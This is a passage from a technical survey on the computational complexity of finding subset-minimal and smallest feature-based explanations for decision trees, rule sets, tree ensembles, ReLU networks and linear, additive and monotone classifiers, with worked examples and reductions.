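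The algorithm separates the two difficulties, choosing a set and checking it. Step 1 chooses a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard but involves only the list and not the classifier. Step 2 checks one set at a time, with the same verifier that deletion uses. Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues, in *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, use this approach for the more general problem of finding the fewest constraints that contradict one another. A smallest explanation is the special case of finding the fewest feature values that contradict the statement "the decision is different".

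### Lower bounds from an unfinished run

The argument for correctness also applies before the search ends. If the current h has 40 features and fails its check, every sufficient set has at least 40 features. This bound never falls as the list grows, because any set that hits the longer list also hits the shorter one. If we stop the run after an hour, we still have a proven lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation.

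It does not give an explanation, because every h so far has failed. Deletion returns an explanation but no lower bound. If we run both, the size of the smallest explanation must lie between the lower bound and the size of the explanation that deletion returns.

Rollon, Larrosa and Petrova (2025), in *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving*, combine two searches in this way to find lowest-cost solutions to constraint problems. One process computes minimum-cost hitting sets and raises the lower bound. The other looks for any hitting set that costs less than the best solution so far, which is easier to find, and gradually lowers the upper bound. The two processes share the sets they discover. On one satellite-scheduling problem, neither the combined search nor the lower-bounding process alone could finish within 30 minutes. The combined search proved that the lowest cost was between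 245 and 263, while the lower-bounding process alone narrowed it only to between 234 and 271.

Shrinking each counterexample before adding it to the list makes the lower bound rise faster, because a smaller set can be hit in fewer ways. To shrink one, we reset its changed features to their values in x one at a time, checking each time whether changing the others can still flip the decision. If it can't, the features outside the reduced set are sufficient, which also gives a new upper bound. In the running example, the first counterexample gives {1,2,3} and a lower bound of 1. Resetting feature 1 leaves {2,3}, which cannot flip the decision, so {1} is sufficient and the upper bound is also 1 after two checks.

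*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) computes bounds of this kind for neural networks. While one process deletes features, another tests whether changing a single pixel can flip the decision, and then whether changing a pair can. These tests take fairly little computation because almost the whole image stays fixed. A pixel that can flip the decision alone belongs to every explanation, so the deletion process can skip checking it. The remaining pixels form a graph, with an edge between any two that can flip the decision together. Every explanation must contain at least one end of each edge, so the lower bound is the number of pixels that can flip the decision alone plus the smallest number of nodes that touch every edge.

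Computing that number of nodes exactly is NP-hard, but any collection of edges in which no two share a pixel gives a lower bound, because each of those edges needs a different pixel. If deletion returns 7 features and the lower bound is 5, the explanation is at most 7/5 = 1.4 times as large as a smallest one.

After an hour per image, this ratio averaged 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Bassan and Katz chose the images on which the networks were least confident. Changing one or two pixels probably flips the decision more often on these images than usual. When no change to one or two features can flip a decision, singles and pairs give a lower bound of 0, and only larger contrastive sets can raise it.

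### Why the number of checks can explode

Suppose a classifier has 100 binary features and outputs 1 if at least 50 of them are 1. At the input where all features are 1, any 50 features are sufficient to explain the decision and no 49 are, so every subset-minimal explanation has exactly 50 features and is also a smallest explanation. Deletion finds one in 100 checks.

The hitting set algorithm needs about 10²⁹ checks to reach the same answer. Flipping the decision requires changing at least 51 features, so every contrastive set on the algorithm's list has at least 51. If a set T of 49 features hits every set on the list, the algorithm cannot rule out an explanation of that size. T misses only one contrastive set, which consists of all 51 features outside T, so that set must be on the list before the algorithm can rule out 49. The same is true for each of the roughly 10²⁹ choices of T.

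This argument comes from Berg, Bacchus and Poole's *Abstract Cores in Implicit Hitting Set MaxSat Solving*, which makes it for problems where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. In a 2019 solver competition, 11 problems had the same structure as this example. A leading hitting set solver failed to solve 8 of them within an hour each, while the best solvers of other kinds solved all 11 in under ten seconds each.

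Berg and colleagues fix the problem by adding counting constraints to the solver. In the example, the single constraint "a hitting set contains at least 50 of these 100 features" replaces all 10²⁹ sets. Their solver groups variables that often occur together in the sets it has found, then looks for constraints on how many variables in a group must be chosen. With this addition it solved 433 of the competition's unweighted problems, up from 397.

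The threshold classifier is linear, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a smallest explanation for linear classifiers. The 10²⁹ checks therefore come from the choice of algorithm and don't measure how hard the classifier is to explain.

For neural networks, however, there is reason to expect that every algorithm of this type will sometimes need very many checks. Suppose some algorithm always found a smallest explanation with polynomially many calls to a verifier and a hitting set solver, and polynomial work in between. An NP oracle can answer both kinds of call, so a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could answer every question in Σ₂ᵖ. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The ten questions of the binary search do not contradict this, because a Σ₂ᵖ oracle does both the choosing and the checking in a single call.

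Many decisions are much easier to explain than the worst case. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues computed every abductive and contrastive explanation for decisions by boosted tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. A complete list includes the smallest explanation and proves that it is smallest. On the six datasets, the average number of solver calls per decision ranged from 16, for predicting whether loans will go bad, to 748, for German credit ratings. The hardest decision took 7,829 calls. A complete list is infeasible for the threshold classifier, which has about 10²⁹ subset-minimal explanations for that one decision.

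### Why deletion cannot prove that its result is smallest

Deletion finds a smallest explanation in the threshold example, and it may do so for many other classifiers. But we can't tell from its checks when it has.

The running example, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), and the simpler classifier g = x2 AND x3 both output 1 at (1,1,1). Deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 returns {2,3} for both, after the same checks and with the same counterexamples, (0,0,1) and (0,1,0). This is the smallest explanation for g, but for f it is twice as large as {1}. We therefore cannot tell from the record of the search whether {2,3} is the smallest explanation.

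The counterexamples from deletion sometimes rule out every smaller set. In the search on f, however, they show only that {1,2} and {1,3} are contrastive. Feature 1 hits both, so the lower bound is 1 and a smaller explanation is still possible. For g, the solver could instead have returned (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), which show that features 2 and 3 can each flip the decision alone. Every sufficient set must then contain both, which proves that {2,3} is smallest. This proof relies on the hitting set bound, which deletion alone does not compute.

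Subset-minimal and smallest explanations also differ in whether a logical formula can define them. Arenas and colleagues study a query language in which a user can state that one partial input extends another and that the classifier accepts a given input. A formula in this language can define subset-minimal explanations, but they prove that no formula can define smallest ones, even if all the classifiers are decision trees.

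The proof uses trees that output 1 if all the features in either of two blocks are 1. When every feature is 1, these blocks are the only subset-minimal explanations. If they have equal size, both are smallest explanations, but if the second has one more feature than the first, only the first is. Any fixed formula fails to distinguish these two cases once the blocks are large enough. Arenas and colleagues therefore add a relation that compares the number of features in two partial inputs, and prove that neither this relation nor inclusion can be defined from the other.

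## The complexity gap in decision trees, rule sets, ensembles and neural networks

The gap in difficulty between finding a subset-minimal explanation and finding a smallest one depends on the classifier, mainly on how hard it is to check sufficiency. When the check takes polynomial time, deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time, but finding a smallest one is usually still NP-hard. When the check is hard, both tasks are hard, and finding a smallest explanation is typically one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, in Σ₂ᵖ.

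In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP. The last column gives the complexity of deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

| Model | Sufficiency check | One subset-minimal explanation | A smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
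| Data sample only | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Hamming distance, one neighbour | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Hamming distance, three or more | hard | hard | NP-hard |
| Random forest or boosted trees, fixed number of trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
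| Random forest or boosted trees, any number of trees | coNP-complete | hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision set or decision list | coNP-complete | hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An easy check does not always leave a gap. For a single linear classifier, for example, even a smallest explanation takes only polynomial time.

### Decision trees

The gap is clearest in decision trees, where deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time but finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues proved the hardness by translating a problem about directed graphs into a decision tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler proof that starts from the smallest hitting set problem.

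Suppose a museum has five junctions in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a corridor between each junction and the next. A camera at a junction covers every corridor that ends there. Covering all four corridors with as few cameras as possible means finding a smallest hitting set for {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}.

To turn this into a question about explanations, we give the classifier one binary feature per junction. For each of the four corridors, we take the input with a 1 at the corridor's two ends and a 0 everywhere else. We then build a decision tree that outputs 1 on these inputs and 0 on all others.

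| Corridor | Input on which the tree outputs 1 | Features that exclude this input if fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | (1,1,0,0,0) | 1 or 2 |
| 2 to 3 | (0,1,1,0,0) | 2 or 3 |
| 3 to 4 | (0,0,1,1,0) | 3 or 4 |
| 4 to 5 | (0,0,0,1,1) | 4 or 5 |

The tree tests the features in order, starting with feature 1 at the root. A branch ends at a leaf labelled 0 as soon as none of the four inputs follows it. The tree has 14 tests and 15 leaves, four of them labelled 1.

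The decision to explain is the output 0 at (0,0,0,0,0). A set S is sufficient if fixing its features at 0 excludes all four inputs in the table. This happens exactly when every corridor has an end in S, so the sufficient sets are exactly the camera placements that cover every corridor. The set {2,4} is a smallest explanation, because no single junction touches all four corridors. The set {1,3,5} is larger but still subset-minimal, and deletion returns this set if it tries removing features 2 and 4 first.

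The same construction works for any list of sets. Each set adds one branch with at most n tests, so we can build the tree in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for smallest explanations of decision trees would therefore find the fewest cameras for any building. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete for arbitrary layouts, though easy for a single row of junctions. The tree tests its features in the same order on every branch, so requiring a fixed order does not make smallest explanations easier to find.

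The contrastive explanations of a decision tree show why a smallest abductive explanation is hard to find. For each leaf with a different class from x, we collect the features whose tests x fails on the way to it. Changing these features is enough to reach that leaf, and every contrastive set contains all the features collected for at least one such leaf. A tree therefore has at most as many contrastive explanations as leaves, and we can list them all in polynomial time. The shortest one on the list is a smallest contrastive explanation. To find a smallest abductive explanation, we still have to choose a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every explanation on the list, and this step is NP-hard.

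Trying every set of at most k of the n features takes about nᵏ checks, which is polynomial for any fixed k. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard in k, so an algorithm probably can't avoid an exponent on n that grows with k.

### Decision diagrams, data samples and nearest neighbours

A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge again, but no path may test the same feature twice. To check a set S, Barceló and colleagues delete every edge that disagrees with the values of S and look at which leaves are still reachable from the root. This works because of the ban on repeated tests. Without it, a path might require feature 1 to be 0 at one node and 1 at a later one, and no input could follow it. Every decision tree is also a free binary decision diagram once we remove any repeated tests, so finding a smallest explanation is at least as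 hard for diagrams as for trees.

The gap also appears when there is no model to analyse, only a table of inputs and their decisions. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, call a set of features sufficient for a sample if every row that agrees with x on those features has the same decision as x. For each row with a different decision, the features on which it differs from x form a contrastive set. As with decision trees, this gives a short list of sets to hit.

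Their algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation in time proportional to the size of the table. For each row with a different decision, it counts how many of the remaining features distinguish that row from x. If deleting a feature lowers a count to zero, nothing distinguishes that row from x any more, so the algorithm restores the feature permanently. Marques-Silva and colleagues use the set cover problem to prove that deciding whether an explanation of at most k features exists is NP-complete.

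In their experiments, however, the two tasks took about the same time on 30 datasets with between 1,000 and over a million rows and between 10 and 250 features. On the slowest dataset, finding a subset-minimal explanation took 71.3 seconds and finding a smallest one took 66.8 seconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to list the contrastive explanations, which was over eight hours for the slowest dataset. The algorithm for a subset-minimal explanation doesn't need that list, because it can also work directly on the differences between x and the other rows.

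Explanations from a sample also give a weaker guarantee, because they are only guaranteed to hold for inputs in the sample. In one of the paper's examples, the sample contains 7 of the 16 possible inputs. Feature 1 alone is sufficient for the sample but not for all 16 inputs, for which every subset-minimal explanation has two features. A smallest explanation from a sample can therefore be smaller than any set of features that is sufficient for the classifier itself.

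Nearest-neighbour classifiers store labelled examples and give a new input the majority class of the stored examples closest to it. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove, also by reduction from vertex cover, that finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard for any fixed odd number of neighbours and for all the distances they study. How hard it is to find a subset-minimal explanation depends on the distance and the number of neighbours.

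With one neighbour, the check is easy for binary features and the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two inputs differ. For each stored example v of another class, we build the input that copies x on S and v everywhere else. Of all the inputs that agree with x on S, this one is the most favourable to v, so if v is not the nearest example to it, v is not the nearest to any of them. The check therefore needs only one trial for each such v.

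With three neighbours, two examples of another class must be close to the same input. Where those two differ, the input can match only one of them, and the number of ways to divide the matches between them grows exponentially. Barceló and colleagues prove that the check is then hard, and so is finding a subset-minimal explanation. With Euclidean distance, both are easy again for any fixed number of neighbours, because being closer to one example than to another is a linear condition on the input, and linear programming can test such conditions quickly.

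Solvers worked well for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, even on the NP-hard problems. Barceló and colleagues report computing explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples.

### Rule sets and rule lists

A decision set is a collection of if-then rules for one class, with a default class for inputs that no rule covers. A decision list tries its rules in order and uses the first one that applies. Both are easy to read, but Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a single subset-minimal explanation is coNP-hard, even when no rule has more than three conditions.

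Suppose a lender approves an application if any of these rules applies, and refuses it otherwise:

- the applicant has a job but no home
- the applicant has a home but no guarantor
- the applicant has a guarantor but no job
- the applicant has all three
- the applicant has none of them

The five rules cover all eight possible cases, so the lender approves everyone and the only subset-minimal explanation for any approval is the empty set. An applicant who has all three features gets a loan under the fourth rule, but none of that rule's three conditions is needed in the explanation.

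With three features we can check every case by hand. In general, deciding whether a set of rules covers every case is coNP-complete, even if each rule has at most three conditions. We could use an algorithm that finds subset-minimal explanations to decide this, for the same reason that we could use it to detect a constant network.

Decision trees avoid this problem because every input reaches exactly one leaf. A tree without contradictory branches is constant exactly when all its leaves have the same label. Rules can overlap and leave gaps, so checking whether they cover every case may require considering many of them together. Contrastive explanations are also harder to find for rules. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal one is NP-hard, whereas for decision trees even a smallest one can be found in polynomial time.

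Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. A decision set is a Boolean formula in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs in which each AND is a rule. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that deciding whether a prediction by such a formula has an explanation of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The result also holds for decision lists, since any decision set can be written as one. Finding either kind of explanation is therefore hard for rules, as it is for neural networks.

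### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest takes a majority vote among its decision trees, while boosted trees add up weighted scores. Checking whether a set of feature values guarantees the prediction is easy for a single tree but coNP-complete for a combination of many trees. Ordyniak and colleagues show this for trees with at most two tests each by encoding the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains a given number of vertices that are all connected to one another, in a forest.

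Take four people, A, B, C and D. Everyone knows everyone else, except that D has never met A or B. Each feature records whether we invite a person, and we want to know whether we can invite three people who all know one another. The forest has 21 trees:

- For each of the two pairs of strangers, four identical trees vote 0 if we invite both people and 1 otherwise.
- For each of the four people, one tree votes 1 if we invite that person and 0 otherwise.
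- Nine more trees always vote 0.

The forest outputs 1 if at least 11 trees vote 1. If we invite nobody, only the eight trees for the pairs of strangers vote 1, so the output is 0. Inviting A, B and C adds three votes and changes the output to 1. Inviting two strangers removes at least four votes, and the four trees for individual people can add back at most four, so the output stays at 0. The forest outputs 1 only when we invite A, B and C.

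If A and C were strangers too, there would be no suitable group of three, and the same construction would give a forest that always outputs 0. The empty set would then be the only subset-minimal explanation of the decision when nobody is invited. In general, we can tell from a subset-minimal explanation whether some k people all know one another. When k is part of the input, this is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

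Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when every tree has constant size, so making the trees smaller does not solve the problem. They also report a technical gap in an earlier hardness proof for random forests and in other similar proofs, so their paper is safer to rely on for this result.

### What a fixed number of trees changes

If the number of trees is fixed, we can turn the ensemble into a single decision tree. Ordyniak and colleagues attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Every path then passes through one leaf of each original tree, and the path's label is the majority label of those leaves.

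With t trees of at most m leaves each, the combined tree has at most mᵗ leaves. For a fixed t, this is polynomial in m, so the check and deletion both take polynomial time. Three trees with 100 leaves each (300 in total) give a combined tree of at most a million leaves, which a computer can handle. A hundred trees with eight leaves each (800 in total) could give one with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ leaves.

For an ensemble with a fixed number of trees, finding a smallest explanation drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP. It remains NP-hard because it is already NP-hard for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues first list all the contrastive explanations, which takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed, and then look for a smallest hitting set. The complexity gap between subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal explanations is then the same for a small ensemble as for a single tree.

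Probably no algorithm can remove t from the exponent. Bassan and colleagues show that, with the number of trees as the parameter, the check is equivalent to the complement of the clique problem, for which no such algorithm is known. They advise practitioners who need explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This advice is based on worst-case bounds, not measured running times, so a solver may still do well on a particular large forest.

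Limiting the number of models in an ensemble does not make every kind of ensemble easier to explain. In an earlier conference version of their study, Ordyniak and colleagues also examined ensembles of ordered binary decision diagrams, in which every path of a diagram tests the features in the same order. If all the diagrams share one order, a fixed number of them is as easy to explain as a fixed number of trees. If their orders differ, finding a subset-minimal explanation is coNP-hard even for a constant number of diagrams. One reason is that attaching one diagram to another can create paths that test a feature twice. Contradictory paths cannot simply be cut off as they can in a tree, because they may share edges with valid paths.

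Linear classifiers lose their advantage in even smaller ensembles. Bassan and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete for an ensemble of two linear classifiers, and that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble of five.

### ReLU networks

Both tasks are also hard for neural networks, but finding a smallest explanation is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a reduction from the shortest implicant core problem, which Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The input is a number k and an OR of ANDs, the last of which is called the "core". The problem is to decide whether satisfying some set of at most k of the core's conditions makes the whole formula true, whatever values the remaining variables take.

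For example, take the formula

(x1 AND x2 AND y) OR (x3 AND x4 AND NOT y) OR (x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4)

with k = 3. The core consists of x1, x2, x3 and x4. Fixing all four at 1 makes the formula true, but no three of them are enough. If x1 or x2 is free, setting it to 0 and y to 1 makes all three parts false. If x3 or x4 is free, setting it to 0 and y to 0 does the same. The answer for k = 3 is therefore no.

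A ReLU network can compute any such formula, using the translation of AND and NOT described earlier. However, asking whether an input where the core is true has an explanation of at most three features can give the wrong answer, because the explanation may use the input's value for y. If y is 1, the set {x1, x2, y} is sufficient, and if y is 0, {x3, x4, y} is sufficient. Either way, a three-feature explanation exists, although the correct answer is no.

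Barceló and colleagues fix this by making the variables outside the core too expensive to use. They replace each of them with k + 1 copies, here y1 to y4, and write out the formula once for each copy. The new network outputs 1 only if all four versions of the formula are true:

- version 1 uses y1 in place of y
- version 2 uses y2
- version 3 uses y3
- version 4 uses y4

All four versions share x1 to x4. An explanation with at most three features must leave at least one of y1 to y4 free. In the version with that y, the core features must make the formula true on their own, which takes all four of them. So the new network has no explanation with three or fewer features, and the answer is now correct.

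The same argument works for any formula and any k. An explanation with at most k features cannot fix a variable in all k + 1 versions, so in at least one version it must rely on the core alone. Conversely, if at most k conditions from the core make the original formula true, they make every version true. The network therefore has an explanation of at most k features exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. Since we can build the network in polynomial time, finding a smallest explanation for a network is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

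This construction does not carry over directly to rule sets. The new formula is an AND of several ORs of ANDs, which a network can compute in that form. Writing it as a rule set would require expanding it into a single OR of ANDs, which can take exponentially many rules.

The gap remains when networks are restricted to a few layers. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Combining several networks in a vote does not widen the gap, since one larger network can compute the same vote.

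## Linear, additive and monotone models, where the gap can close

For a linear classifier with two classes, finding a smallest explanation is no harder than finding a subset-minimal one. To find a smallest one, we only need to sort the features by how much changing each could lower the score for the predicted class. The same method works for additive models once we know these amounts. For monotone classifiers, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes two runs of the classifier per feature, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

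### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose it outputs 1 on x, and call the distance from the total down to the threshold the margin. The damage of feature i is the most by which the total can fall when feature i alone varies:

dᵢ = wᵢxᵢ − (the lowest value of wᵢzᵢ over the domain of feature i).

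Each feature contributes its own term to the total, so the damages of several free features add up. A set S is therefore sufficient exactly when

(the sum of dᵢ over all i outside S) ≤ margin.

A smallest explanation frees as many features as this budget allows, which we can achieve by freeing the least damaging features first. To see why, suppose some sufficient set leaves m features free, but these are not the m least damaging ones. Then some free feature j does at least as much damage as some held feature i. Freeing i and holding j instead keeps the number of free features the same and doesn't raise the total damage, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating this exchange gives a sufficient set whose free features are the m least damaging, so freeing features in order of increasing damage frees at least as many as any other sufficient set does.

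For example, take four binary features and the rule 5x1 + 4x2 + 3x3 + 2x4 ≥ 8, with every feature at 1. The total is 14, so the margin is 6, and each feature's damage equals its weight.

| Order of deletion | Features freed | Features kept, with the damage if freed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| least damage first | 4 and 3, total damage 5 | 2 (would make 9), 1 (would make 10) | {1,2} |
| most damage first | 1, damage 5 | 2 (would make 9), 3 (would make 8), 4 (would make 7) | {2,3,4} |

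Both results are subset-minimal, but of the two, only {1,2} is cardinality-minimal. The set {1,3} also has two features. It frees features 2 and 4, which uses up the whole margin. The exchange argument turns it into {1,2} by freeing 3 instead of 2.

The order depends on damage, not weight. At (0,1,1,1) the total is 9, and feature 1 is already at its worst value. We can free it without lowering the total, even though it has the largest weight, but the other three features must all stay. For a decision of 0, a feature's damage is how far it can raise the total, and the summed damage of the freed features must stay strictly below the distance to the threshold.

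Barceló and colleagues used this kind of sorting to show that finding a smallest explanation of a linear classifier with binary features takes polynomial time. The same approach works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms that find one subset-minimal explanation for either kind of model in log-linear time, about as long as sorting the features takes. Earlier exact methods could need exponential time and memory. The new algorithms can also list every subset-minimal explanation, taking at most polynomial time between one and the next.

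Sorting works only for two classes. With more, each rival class has its own margin and its own damages, so a feature that does no damage against one rival may do a lot against another. The museum problem from the previous section can be written as a model of this kind. Each junction becomes a binary feature set to 0, and the predicted class has a constant score of 0. Each corridor becomes a rival class whose score is the sum of the features at its two ends, minus 1.5. A rival can win only if both ends of its corridor are free, so a sufficient set must include at least one end of every corridor. Finding a smallest explanation therefore means finding the fewest cameras that cover every corridor, which is NP-hard if there is no limit on the number of classes.

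In the museum with five junctions in a row, each feature on its own raises the strongest rival from −1.5 to −0.5. Because all five tie, sorting them can still give an order that ends with {1,3,5} instead of {2,4}.

### Neural additive models

An additive model replaces each weighted feature with an arbitrary function of that feature:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, the model outputs 1 if the score is at least 0. In a neural additive model, each fᵢ is a small neural network with one input. The damage of feature i is now fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the lowest value fᵢ can take. The exchange argument depends only on damages adding up, so it still holds.

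It also holds if each free feature may move by at most ε, as long as every feature has its own range. If the free features shared a single limit on change, as they do when the whole input must stay within some Euclidean distance of x, the total damage would generally no longer be the sum of the individual damages.

What is harder than in the linear case is finding the damages. The lowest value of wᵢzᵢ is at one end of the range, but a network's lowest value can be anywhere. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gets by without exact values:

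1. For each feature, compute a lower and an upper bound on the minimum of fᵢ.
2. Ask a verifier whether fᵢ stays at or above the midpoint of the two bounds. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound. Otherwise it becomes the new upper bound.
3. Repeat step 2 until the damage ranges of different features no longer overlap, then sort the features by damage.
4. Search by halving for the largest number of features that we can free from the least damaging end, with one sufficiency check on the whole model at each step.

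If one feature's damage lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and another's between 1.5 and 2.2, we already know which to free first and don't need tighter bounds. Each query in step 2 involves one small network (the test models had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons), and queries for different features can run in parallel. Three queries per feature were often enough to sort them. When the verifier rejects a bound, it usually returns an input that breaks it. The network's value at that input is often close to the true minimum, which gives a much better upper bound than the midpoint.

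Step 4 takes about log₂ n checks. For a credit dataset with 23 features, that is five checks, compared with 23 for ordinary deletion. In the paper's tests, the whole method was faster than deletion on two of three datasets.

Halving would not be safe if the features were unsorted. In any order, there is a single cut-off beyond which we can't free the next feature along with all the earlier ones, because freeing more features never restores a guarantee. But we might still be able to free a later feature if we skip the one that failed. Take the weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 again, and try to free features in the order 3, 2, 4, 1. Freeing feature 3 does 3 units of damage, and freeing feature 2 as well would bring the damage to 7, so the search stops and returns {1,2,4}, even though feature 4 could also be freed. When we sort by damage, every later feature does at least as much damage as the one that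 failed, so none of them can be freed.

The paper's pseudocode for step 4 returns the least damaging features as the explanation, but those are the features to free, and the explanation should be all the others. For more than two classes, the paper proposes subtracting the highest rival score from the winner's score and then running the same algorithm. The highest of several sums is not a sum of one-feature functions, so the exchange argument no longer applies, and sorting fails in the museum example. Comparing the winner with one rival at a time avoids this problem but gives a separate explanation for each rival.

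### What remains hard in additive models

Sorting removes the search through sets of features but not the verification queries, which can be hard even for a network with a single input. The hardness proof uses a ReLU network that treats the binary digits of its input as the truth values of many variables and counts how many clauses of a logical formula they satisfy. Finding the network's highest output then means finding the most clauses that any assignment can satisfy, which is NP-hard.

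The same proof shows that the size of a smallest explanation determines this number. Suppose the formula has m clauses, and the best assignment satisfies M more of them than the digits of x do. We build an additive model from m² sign-reversed copies of the network and give it a score of m² at x. Each copy we free can lower the score by up to M, so we can free at most m²/M copies, rounded down. With ten clauses, that is 12 copies if M is 8, 11 if M is 9 and 10 if M is 10. Each value of M gives a different count, so we can compute M from the size of the explanation.

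Neural additive models are still much easier to explain than general networks. The paper proves that the number of NP-oracle calls needed to find a smallest explanation grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description. For general ReLU networks, even a polynomial number of calls is probably not enough. Subset-minimal and smallest explanations are both hard to find for neural additive models in the worst case, because a one-input network can be hard to minimise.

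*Additive Models Explained* proves that, for additive models, the sufficiency check and the search for a smallest explanation both take polynomial time if each feature has only a few possible values, because we can try them all. The same holds if the components are splines, which are curves made of low-degree polynomial pieces, because we can calculate their lowest points directly. Both problems are coNP-hard if the components are neural networks and the inputs are continuous.

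The paper states the same hardness result for components made of boosted trees. Unless P = NP, that result cannot apply to trees that only compare the feature with fixed thresholds. The sum of such trees is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so evaluating it once in each interval and at each threshold finds its minimum.

### One explanation of a monotone classifier

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature rises. Designers often want this for fairness, so that a better qualification never counts against an applicant. Sorting features by damage doesn't carry over to these classifiers, because the damage from freeing one feature can depend on which others are free. In the running example, which is monotone, we can free feature 1 or feature 2 but not both.

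The sufficiency check still takes very little computation. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, run deletion with two copies of x. Every free feature has its lowest value in the lower copy and its highest value in the upper copy. If the classifier puts both copies in the same class, monotonicity guarantees that class for every input between them.

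Their example is a course grade. The final score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. A score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5.

| Feature tested | Lower copy | Upper copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | 6.5, a C | 9.5, an A | keep |
| exam | 3.5, an E | 9.5, an A | keep |
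| homework | 9, an A | 10, an A | free |
| project | 9, an A | 10, an A | free |

The quiz and the exam together explain the A. The method doesn't use the classifier's internals and runs it only twice per feature. On a bankruptcy-risk dataset it took 24 runs, compared with 1,217 for the sampling method Anchors. For 64% of the decisions, Anchors returned a set of features that was not sufficient for the decision.

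In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) consider families of classifiers where fixing some of a classifier's features gives another classifier in the family. They prove that, for such a family, we can find a subset-minimal explanation of a positive decision in polynomial time exactly when we can decide in polynomial time whether a classifier is positive on every input. If the classifier compares a score with a threshold, it is enough to find the lowest score in polynomial time, or the highest score for a negative decision. We can do this for linear, additive and monotone classifiers.

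Approvals and refusals can differ in how hard they are to explain. A submodular score has diminishing returns, meaning that raising one feature adds less when the others are already high. We can find its lowest value in polynomial time (for features with finitely many ordered values), but finding its highest is NP-hard. A bank that used such a score could therefore explain its approvals quickly, by checking that the lowest possible score still passes, but might struggle to explain its refusals, which requires checking the highest.

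For monotone classifiers with binary features, deletion also guarantees a limit on the explanation's size. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) describes an algorithm that Angluin published in 1988. If every decision of the classifier has an explanation with at most k features, the algorithm can use n queries to find an explanation within that limit for any given decision.

The limit holds for deletion because a subset-minimal explanation of one input is a smallest explanation of another. Suppose deletion returns S for a decision of 1. At the input that has 1 on S and 0 everywhere else, setting any feature of S to 0 changes the decision, so every explanation of that input must contain all of S. In the running example, deletion may return {2,3} at (1,1,1), and {2,3} is the smallest explanation at (0,1,1).

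We can infer little about any particular decision from the limit, because the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND … AND xn) is also monotone, and its explanations can differ greatly in size.

Listing all the explanations for a decision is harder for monotone classifiers than for linear ones. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that deciding whether a monotone classifier has more than n/2 subset-minimal explanations for a decision is NP-complete, so an algorithm that takes only polynomial time between one explanation and the next is unlikely to exist. Their program still listed every abductive and contrastive explanation, including the smallest, for every decision tested on two datasets.

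All of this requires the classifier to be monotone. If it is not, the two copies can agree while an input between them gets another class, and deletion then returns a set that isn't sufficient. Testing for monotonicity afterwards is computationally hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given feature is coNP-complete. The usual solution is to guarantee monotonicity by allowing only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease.

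### A smallest explanation of a monotone classifier

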